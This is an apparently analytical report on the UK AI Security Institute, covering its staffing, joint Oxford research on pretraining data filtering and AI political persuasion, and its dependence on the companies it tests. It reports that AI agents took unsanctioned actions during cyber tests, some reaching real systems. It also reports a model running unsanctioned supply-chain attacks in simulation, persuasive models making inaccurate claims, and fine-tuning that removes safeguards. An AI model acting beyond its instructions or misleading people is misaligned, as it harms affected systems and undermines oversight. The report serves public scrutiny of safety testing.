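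Rumman Chowdhury's appointment did not last. She ran Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded, and had led the largest public event for attacking generative AI models, at the DEF CON hacking conference. In October 2023 Hogarth announced that she would develop the Taskforce's safety infrastructure and its work on the effects of AI on society. In February 2024 he reported that they had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". He gave no other reason. In the same report he named Summerfield as the research director who would lead the work on societal impacts. Chowdhury and Summerfield both had substantial jobs elsewhere, so outside commitments evidently didn't rule out a directorship, but they could make one hard to keep.

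The Institute also brought in whole organisations. The Taskforce had 11 partners by late October 2023, and the Institute had more than 20 by February 2024. Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems, while the security firm Trail of Bits put Heidy Khlaaf in charge of its work for the Taskforce. She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Such partnerships provide specialist skills quickly, without requiring the specialists to leave their employers. However, the government still needs people of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one, because otherwise it would be trusting contractors instead of companies.

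### What the professors added

The Institute's full-time scientists did much of what Gal and Summerfield did for it. Irving led research, and his reputation helped Hogarth recruit. Leung came from a company and became both chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so influence in government didn't depend on a professorship. Summerfield brought expertise in human behaviour that few AI researchers have, but it came from his training, and he would have had it as a full-time employee.

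The clearest benefit a serving professor could bring was a working connection to university research. In November 2024, Gal announced the Academic Engagement Programme, which was meant to connect the Institute's technical staff with academics who study AI safety. In *Our First Year*, published that month, Ilott and Leung also mentioned a recent open call for outside collaborators on safeguards, safety cases and the science of testing models.

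The programme had two parts, joint research projects and workshops, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement*. To join a project, academics sent a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal. The Institute's researchers then worked with each applicant to revise the idea until it interested both sides. Projects usually lasted four to six months, and the Institute could sometimes provide money or computing power. The collaborators were to make their results public, for instance as joint conference papers, free software or datasets.

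Early partners included Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, who was looking for ways to make models less deceptive. Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University worked on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or abilities from a model after training. The Institute also worked with Oxford to produce a survey of unlearning.

The first workshops took place at DEF CON in 2024. Participants discussed weaknesses in the software around generative AI, the risks of building models into other applications, and the malicious use of open and closed models. The AI Safety Institute turned their conclusions into a "problem book", a published list of research questions for others to take up, and used it to choose some of its priorities for collaboration.

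A professor was well placed to start such a programme because he would know that academic partners have to publish and can fit a project of four to six months around teaching. It's less clear how much the programme depended on Gal, since full-time staff with university experience could have designed something similar.

The programme also weakens the case for dual posts in one respect, because it gave the Institute a way to use professors' knowledge without bringing them into government. Levine and Kolter could contribute from their own universities without becoming research directors. But a six-month project could not provide someone to decide, year after year, which questions the Institute's own teams should study. A dual post makes most sense for that job, and only if the professor can give it enough time.

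## Research that Oxford and the Institute did together

Oxford and the Institute share authors on two lines of published research. In one, researchers tried to build open-weight models that never learn dangerous biology, and in the other, they measured how well AI changes people's minds. Each paper lists its authors' affiliations and the support they received, so an outsider can judge what the university and the government each contributed and whether the work required anyone to be affiliated with both.

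The red team's testing of companies' safeguards is separate government work. It assumes the developer can repair the model afterwards, which is impossible once others have downloaded copies.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. By mid-2025 researchers had tried many ways to make models resist such tampering, but attackers could consistently undo these defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters.

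In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach. They removed the material before training, so that there would be nothing to recover, instead of teaching a finished model to hide what it knew. The team came from the Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases its models openly. They chose biology that could help someone make a weapon, but worked only with "proxy" knowledge, meaning related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves.

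The full filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 biology documents. This took very little computing power. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms, and these stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell weapons-related biology from other text, so it could keep a document such as a school textbook that happened to use two of the terms. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

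The strictest filter, however, did not use the classifier. It removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version did the same in the main phase and used the classifier only in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Christ Church wrote that the filter took out "only the relevant materials", around 8–9% of the data. That overstates the filter's precision, because 8–9% is the share that contained suspicious words, and the researchers had deliberately chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

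They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. These models are small; the largest open-weight model in the persuasion research described below has nearly 60 times as many parameters.

For comparison, they trained an identical model on unfiltered data and protected copies of it with two existing methods. The first, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal processing. The second adds latent adversarial training, in which trainers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then train it not to respond.

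The team found that a model could beat chance on the standard test of weapons-related biology without any knowledge of the subject. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions in a harder format, where the model evaluates each answer without the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. On the multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking reduced scores slightly more than filtering did.

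Filtering did best when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and the team estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the existing defences. Even harmless retraining on encyclopaedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it made no difference to the filtered models. This matters because organisations routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own data without intending to remove safeguards.

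O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability from filtering when they tested the models on 53 subjects outside biology, on common-sense reasoning and on text comprehension. This doesn't establish how much ability a frontier model would lose, because the team trained its models only until they could score 50% on the standard weapons-related test, and the models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The team also acknowledges that removing so much data could have effects that ordinary tests miss.

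The team also found limits to the protection. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so it complements filtering, but no defence the team tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is also not very much in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which a determined person could rent. The researchers think good training material would be harder to assemble, since the public test and its dataset cost more than $200,000 to make. This would be a bigger obstacle for an amateur than for a well-funded group.

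The word list, the retraining material and the test questions also came from the same public project on weapons-related biology, so the filter might work less well on knowledge the project didn't cover. The researchers took the test as their target and did not settle where to draw the line between dangerous and legitimate biology.

Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of harm. A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, so filtering out those documents can remove it. Other teams had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered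 models' test scores.

EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project so that other researchers can study them. The team withheld the documents it had filtered out.

### Who did the filtering work

The University of Oxford (2025) announced in August that Oxford, EleutherAI and the Institute had conducted the research. Seven of the ten authors list the Institute as an affiliation, and three list EleutherAI. Only Gal and Davies list Oxford, and both also list the Institute.

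According to the paper's note on contributions, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training. Stephen Casper of the Institute led the comparison with other safeguards and the attempts to break the models. Davies was one of five people who gave technical, logistical and writing support. Gal, Irving and Biderman advised.

Christ Church calls Gal the "senior author", a term scientists usually use for the person who supervised a project. Gal was one of three advisers the term could describe, and Biderman is listed last, where the senior author usually appears.

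The authors acknowledge no resources from Oxford. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. The team ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a computing cluster that the GW4 group of universities helps maintain. A Cambridge fellowship partly funded O'Brien. The preprint has no competing-interests statement alongside its acknowledgements and contributions.

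The project needed people who could train models from scratch, which EleutherAI had, and people practised at breaking safeguards, which the Institute had. Neither task required government powers. The team used existing research datasets rather than secret intelligence about weapons, and other groups had already studied filtering in smaller models. EleutherAI could probably have found a university laboratory to attack its models, though perhaps not one that could spare so many people.

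Having no product to protect gave a public body one advantage over a company. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data by then, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged success. The joint team published both. EleutherAI would presumably have done so anyway, since it normally publishes openly. It also wrote its own account, *Deep Ignorance*, with a disclaimer that the views in it were not necessarily those of its partners.

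The paper gives little reason to think that Gal needed his dual post to advise on the project. Irving advised on it as a full-time official, and Gal could have done so from Oxford as an outside collaborator. Gal's advice may still have been important. The authors call the advising "extensive", which could mean anything from regular meetings to involvement in every experiment.

### How conversations with AI change political opinions

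Oxford had a larger part in the persuasion research. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, examines what makes a model persuasive and was published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The same day, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) presented the study as a joint project of the AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department, in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

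The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults recruited online. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) put the total at nearly 77,000 participants, but the exact figure, 76,977, is the number of times someone took part. Some people joined more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 individuals.

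Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The 707 statements were politically balanced, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which excluded changes that would have happened anyway. Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation.

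The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025. More capable ones have since replaced them.

Across all the conditions, a conversation with a model moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points. If people in the control group averaged 50 out of 100 at the end, those who had talked to a model would have averaged about 59. The figure measures the average change in rating, not the share of people who changed sides. Some may have moved a long way and others not at all, and a person who went from 20 to 40 still disagreed with the statement.

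A written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

A model's size mattered less than the training it received after its initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that they assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one further.

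The team also built a system that scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one most likely to persuade. The system added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' 7.3-point effect. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model of its own and avoid the safeguards on commercial products.

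Giving a model information about someone's opinions or background made little difference, adding less than half a point on average. This counts against the fear, familiar since the Cambridge Analytica affair, that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

The most effective of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports this as a 27% improvement, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than a difference of 2.3 points.

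Many of the claims were inaccurate. The researchers had an AI system check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the average effect rose to 15.9 points, and the share of inaccurate claims rose to 30%, from an average of 16%.

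The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggested that a model producing many facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, making models more truthful would be worthwhile for its own sake but would not necessarily make them less persuasive.

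The sample was not representative of the UK, though weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the results. A more serious doubt is whether people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and on average they continued for seven, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

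### AI against expert persuaders

Unlike the *Science* study, which compared models with one another, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people. The preprint appeared in June 2026 under the broader title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark (2026) quoted the original conclusion that AI was more persuasive in conversation than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". In the revised version, the authors claim only that AI was more persuasive than the experts they tested, and only in text. That is a fairer summary, since nobody in the experiments spoke aloud or met face to face.

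The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people, not counting the human persuaders, took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten UK policies with a persuader, without being told whether it was a model or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study.

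The researchers gave the human side a good deal of help. They held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited about the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policies, and paid them to prepare. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

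| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which its lead before the coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6. For the coaching, debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that showed them how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

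Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the quantity of information mattered, but the restriction changed both the length and the timing of replies, so the result can't separate their effects.

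Here too, quantity seemed to matter more than accuracy, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

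In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. But they had to type their appeals and could not paste in prepared text, so the test may have understated how persuasive they are in their usual work.

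Most of the effect on opinion faded within months. In September 2026 the team resurveyed earlier participants, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The team also found no detectable effect on a new donation. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is much less alarming than the original result, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up, which the researchers have not yet tested.

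When the *Science* study came out, AISI said there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for large-scale malicious persuasion. In the 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to converse with the public. Those reports show that people are trying this, but not how many people have changed their minds as a result.

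### Authors and funding

| | Data filtering (2025) | Persuasion in *Science* (2025) | AI against experts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Authors listing the Institute | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Authors listing Oxford | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Authors listing both | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Funding or other support | Donated chips; a fellowship for one author | DSIT; Leverhulme Trust | The Institute |
| Competing interests | No statement with the acknowledgements | None declared | None declared |

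Hackenburg and Summerfield listed both Oxford and the Institute as affiliations on the two persuasion papers, as did Hannah Rose Kirk on the second. Helen Margetts was the only Oxford author on either paper who did not also list the Institute. The other authors' affiliations included the London School of Economics and Stanford, and for the *Science* study also the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell.

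Both papers declare no competing interests. That is compatible with the researchers' ties to the Institute, which are shown in the affiliations and funding statements. The Institute also has no persuasive product to sell. However, it paid for the research in the 2026 preprint, supplied most of the authors and was one of the two bodies that approved the work.

The researchers preregistered their main experiments, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. This is reassuring because a body that studies the risks of AI might welcome a striking result. The researchers did not preregister the September follow-up, but its findings made their headline result less dramatic.

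The Institute's involvement also limited what other scientists could check. Its policy forbids sharing conversation transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The 2026 authors released their code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. Other researchers can rerun the statistical analysis, but they can't count the claims in the full set of transcripts themselves. A university might have imposed similar limits, and the *Science* team also withheld its raw conversations to protect privacy.

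### What persuasion research needed from each side

Oxford contributed expertise and ethical review. Hackenburg and Margetts had co-written work on AI and political microtargeting in 2023, so the university was working on the subject before *Science* published the joint study. The Oxford Internet Institute's ethics committee approved both projects. Such research needs a university or similar institution because researchers are deliberately changing people's political opinions, and someone independent of the experiment should decide whether that is acceptable. Oxford was not the only possible reviewer, since an MIT committee also approved the *Science* study.

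The government supplied money and engineers. Institute staff helped train and run the models for the *Science* study. For the later experiments, Institute engineer Ed Saunders led work on the software that paired participants with human or AI persuaders as they arrived, a kind of project for which university departments seldom have engineers to spare.

The money was useful, but a large academic grant could probably have covered the cost. Participants received about £12 an hour, so their time in the 2026 conversations would have cost roughly £50,000. The questionnaires, the tournament and the expert persuaders would have added a good deal to that. The researchers used commercial models, without the pre-release access that developers give the Institute.

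Academics had also done similar research without the Institute. David Rand of MIT, who shared the senior role on the *Science* paper with Summerfield, published a 2024 study of how conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Without government support, Rand, Margetts and the others might have run a smaller version of the *Science* study, with fewer models or fewer issues.

It is more likely that Summerfield's dual post mattered to this work than that Gal's mattered to the filtering project. Summerfield helped conceive and design the *Science* experiments and supervised the 2026 ones. The work ran from December 2024 to September 2026, far longer than the usual four to six months for a project in the Institute's academic programme. As a research director, he could keep the Institute's money and engineers on one question for that long, and as a professor of psychology, he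 was well suited to choose the question.

Even so, a full-time scientist at the Institute could have run the programme with outside academics as partners. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics and Luke Hewitt of Stanford helped design both sets of experiments, and neither listed an Institute affiliation on either paper.

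## The objection that the Institute depends on the companies it tests

The Institute's staff can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and a developer that dislikes the results of one test can refuse the next. Staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Even an honest tester who expects to need the same company's help in six months might pick an easier test or soften the wording of a report, perhaps without noticing. Several of the Institute's senior scientists also came from those companies, and some of the companies help to pay for a research programme that the Institute runs.

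### Access that a company can refuse

Companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to cooperate on testing, but this voluntary system was under strain within about six months. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Security Institute the pre-release access it wanted to their latest models. Even when a company cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to the model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that outside software uses, and they could not inspect its training data.

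The researchers also warned of a "bait-and-switch" problem, in which a company could submit one version of a model and build its products on another. Even small changes between the two might override safety features, so the public could learn little about the second version from a clean result for the first. The researchers didn't accuse any company of doing this deliberately.

Many of the evaluators the researchers interviewed thought that existing tests suited companies better than regulators or the public. They compared the system to testing a new drug by standards that only its manufacturer had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. They concluded that testing is meaningful only if a public body can keep a product off the market. This is fair when a company would rather not fix a problem, but it goes too far as a general rule. OpenAI fixed the biological weapons vulnerabilities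 that the Institute found in GPT-5, even though nobody could have forced it to.

By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but still objected to its reliance on voluntary cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

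Two months later the Institute did lose access, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting British staff test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the company had left the Institute out of its pre-release testing. After Anthropic and OpenAI released further models on 22 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

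Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, told the chair of the Commons business committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating for the Institute's recent unflattering report on Mythos 5, since retaliation would not explain why it excluded the other organisations. No source says that it was retaliating. UK officials described a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies to the Financial Times, but Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision when ITPro reported it.

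The American government's explanation is also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that the policy had been to review every new frontier model before foreign partners saw it. Yet only a few weeks earlier, the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American agencies may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

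*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days and concludes that the Institute can no longer take it for granted. Ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. But if the reports were right, the Institute depends on Washington as well as on the companies, and even a developer that wanted its model tested might be unable to hand it over.

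Researchers from the Oxford Martin School had warned of this in July, when they told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. The Commons science committee published a similar warning the next day, according to the school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). But in August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

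In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Twelve days later, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and was offering them independent evaluation by the Institute, which they can decline.

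### Partnerships and shared funding

Legal powers would not satisfy every critic. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the Taskforce's early evaluations through Trail of Bits, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies. She responded to the change of name in February 2025, when the Institute also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she warned that superficial scrutiny could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She called for independent evaluation, which she said "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

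Khlaaf's main subject was defence, and she did not accuse the Institute of favouring a company. But her principle conflicts with how the Institute works, because its staff tell developers about the flaws they find and often help to fix them. A law compelling companies to hand over their models would meet the Ada Lovelace Institute's demand for access without ending this collaboration. Ending it would meet Khlaaf's demand, but testers might then know less about the systems and developers might take longer to fix them.

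The AI Security Institute presents these relationships as a strength, claiming on its website that close collaboration gives it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and lets it support their decisions about safety. That claim is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold details of particular models.

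Some agreements go beyond testing. In February 2025 the government announced that it would explore using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in public services. In the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed that prospect and promised to keep working with the Institute on evaluation. The government was therefore a possible customer of a company whose products it was testing. That could make officials reluctant to embarrass a supplier, but it also gives them a practical reason to want accurate results.

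The Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, on the security and social effects of voice systems. In joint research, the partners normally have to agree on what to study and when to publish. The most important term for the Institute's independence is whether the company can delay or change a publication for reasons other than security.

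The clearest financial tie is the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that the Institute leads. By February 2026 it had £27m for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI and Microsoft had just joined Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as backers. Other backers included the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller funders and two British public agencies.

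| Company | Dealings with the Institute | Listed backer of the Alignment Project | Past ties of senior people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplies models for testing | Yes | Leung and Irving worked there |
| Anthropic | Supplies models for testing | Yes | Hogarth held shares, since sold |
| Google DeepMind | Supplies models for testing; research agreement | No | Irving and Summerfield worked there |
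| Microsoft | Promised access before the Bletchley summit | Yes | None reported among the leaders |
| Amazon Web Services | Supports research through the project | Yes | None reported among the leaders |

The money goes to outside researchers, while the Institute's government budget pays the salaries of the staff who test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Some of the support may not be cash. When it launched the project, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. Losing a backer would hurt the project, but it would not stop the Institute from testing models.

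Companies could have more influence over which questions researchers study. A developer would probably rather support work on making its models reliable than work on whether it should build them at all. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the hardest problems needed independent teams testing different assumptions. An advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio leads the project, so the companies have less room to set its direction. Finding out whether they influence it anyway would require comparing the proposals it funded with those it rejected.

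The Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't object to industry money as such. Its researchers noted that effective safety regulators often cost more than £100m a year, and suggested funding them through fees or levies on AI companies, as in medicine and finance. A company has to pay a levy whatever the regulator finds, whereas it can stop making voluntary contributions or attach conditions to them.

The Alignment Project's public backers include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers what checks they had made and how they would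 protect commercially valuable information. She did not allege that Clifford had misused his position, and her letter concerned ARIA, not the Institute. However, his two roles mean that Anthropic's interests could in principle influence the fund through ARIA as well as through the company's own support.

### Professors, officials and former company staff

A professor's university job is secure whether or not OpenAI lets the Institute test its next model. The Education Reform Act 1988 ended lifetime tenure for newly appointed academics in British universities, but a permanent post at Oxford is still among the safer jobs in science. Gal and Summerfield could have left the Institute after a disagreement and still had academic careers.

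A full-time official has much of the same protection from companies, because the government pays the salary and no developer can dismiss a civil servant. But many of the best-paid jobs for someone who can test frontier models are at the companies that make them. An official who hopes for one of these jobs has a reason not to antagonise those companies that a professor who intends to return to a university laboratory doesn't have.

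That advantage shrinks if the professor's own research depends on companies. AI developers give university groups money and computing power, and they hire many doctoral graduates. A supervisor willing to antagonise a company at his own risk might still hesitate for his students' sake. These ties are common in the field, and there is no evidence that they affected Gal's or Summerfield's decisions.

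Former company employees may have friends at their old firm or hope to go back. Conflict-of-interest rules can make them sell shares but can't remove these personal ties. They may also keep habits of thought they learned there. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving blamed his old view of independent research partly on having his "AI lab blinders on", though he was describing a mistake about where good research could happen, not leniency towards an old employer. But experience inside a company can also help a tester know where to look for faults.

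In practice the groups overlap. Summerfield joined the Institute as both an Oxford professor and a former DeepMind scientist.

A secure salary also doesn't guarantee access to models. If a developer refused to provide one, the professor would be no better able to test it than any other employee of the Institute. His dual post makes it easier to resign in protest, but he might not be able to explain his reasons in public. Mint reported that strict non-disclosure agreements bind the Institute's workers, and a research director with a university job presumably had to accept similar terms.

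### What the Institute published about leading models

The best reply to the objection is that the Institute kept publishing findings that were, to varying degrees, awkward for developers.

In April 2026 the Institute reported on Anthropic's original Mythos model. Two days later ministers used the findings to warn businesses in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, writing that the Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The Institute also estimated that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight months as before. Farrell (2026) reports in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that Mythos was the first model to complete, without human help, all 32 steps of the Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would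 usually take a skilled person 20 hours.

The Institute's report on Mythos was alarming for the public, but it is weak evidence that the Institute will contradict a company. Anthropic had already announced that the model was too dangerous to release, and the Institute confirmed its account. A government report that a model is the most capable yet can also be good advertising for the company that made it.

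The August report was less welcome to the developers. In late July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond their instructions during cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that staff counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that some of these actions reached real systems. Staff identified no resulting harm.

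The report also embarrassed the Institute. According to Eastern Eye, the Institute admitted that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It suspended further tests of Mythos and informed the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. An organisation that cared mainly about its reputation would have been tempted to keep quiet. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents of their own by then, so neither company was denying the problem that the Institute exposed.

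The September report is better evidence. On 28 September the AI Security Institute announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.

Politico had reported on the White House's request four days before the Institute published this finding, and access did not return until October. The Institute therefore criticised OpenAI's flagship model while its access to the company's next models was in doubt. OpenAI was also backing the Alignment Project, and Leung, a former OpenAI employee, was in her last days as the Institute's chief technology officer. If fear of losing access, money or friends had controlled what the Institute published, this would have been an obvious report to postpone.

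One report can't show how the Institute behaves every time. OpenAI may not have minded this one being published, for example. But this report and the August one make it hard to maintain the crudest version of the objection, that the Institute depends too much on the companies it tests to criticise them.

### The results that stay private

The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, but the public has seen detailed findings on far fewer. In an account of its first year, the Institute said it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. It also stressed that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Some secrecy is unavoidable, since nobody should publish a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot. But the New York Times reported that the Institute shares much of its private research with certain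 companies as well as government agencies, so the companies may know things about their own models that their customers don't.

Publishing aggregated results also protects companies. In December 2025 the Institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted that the report aggregated results to show general trends. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials praised the "huge strides" companies were making and mentioned that protection still varied between them. Aggregated results don't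 show which companies were behind, which someone choosing a chatbot for a hospital would want to know.

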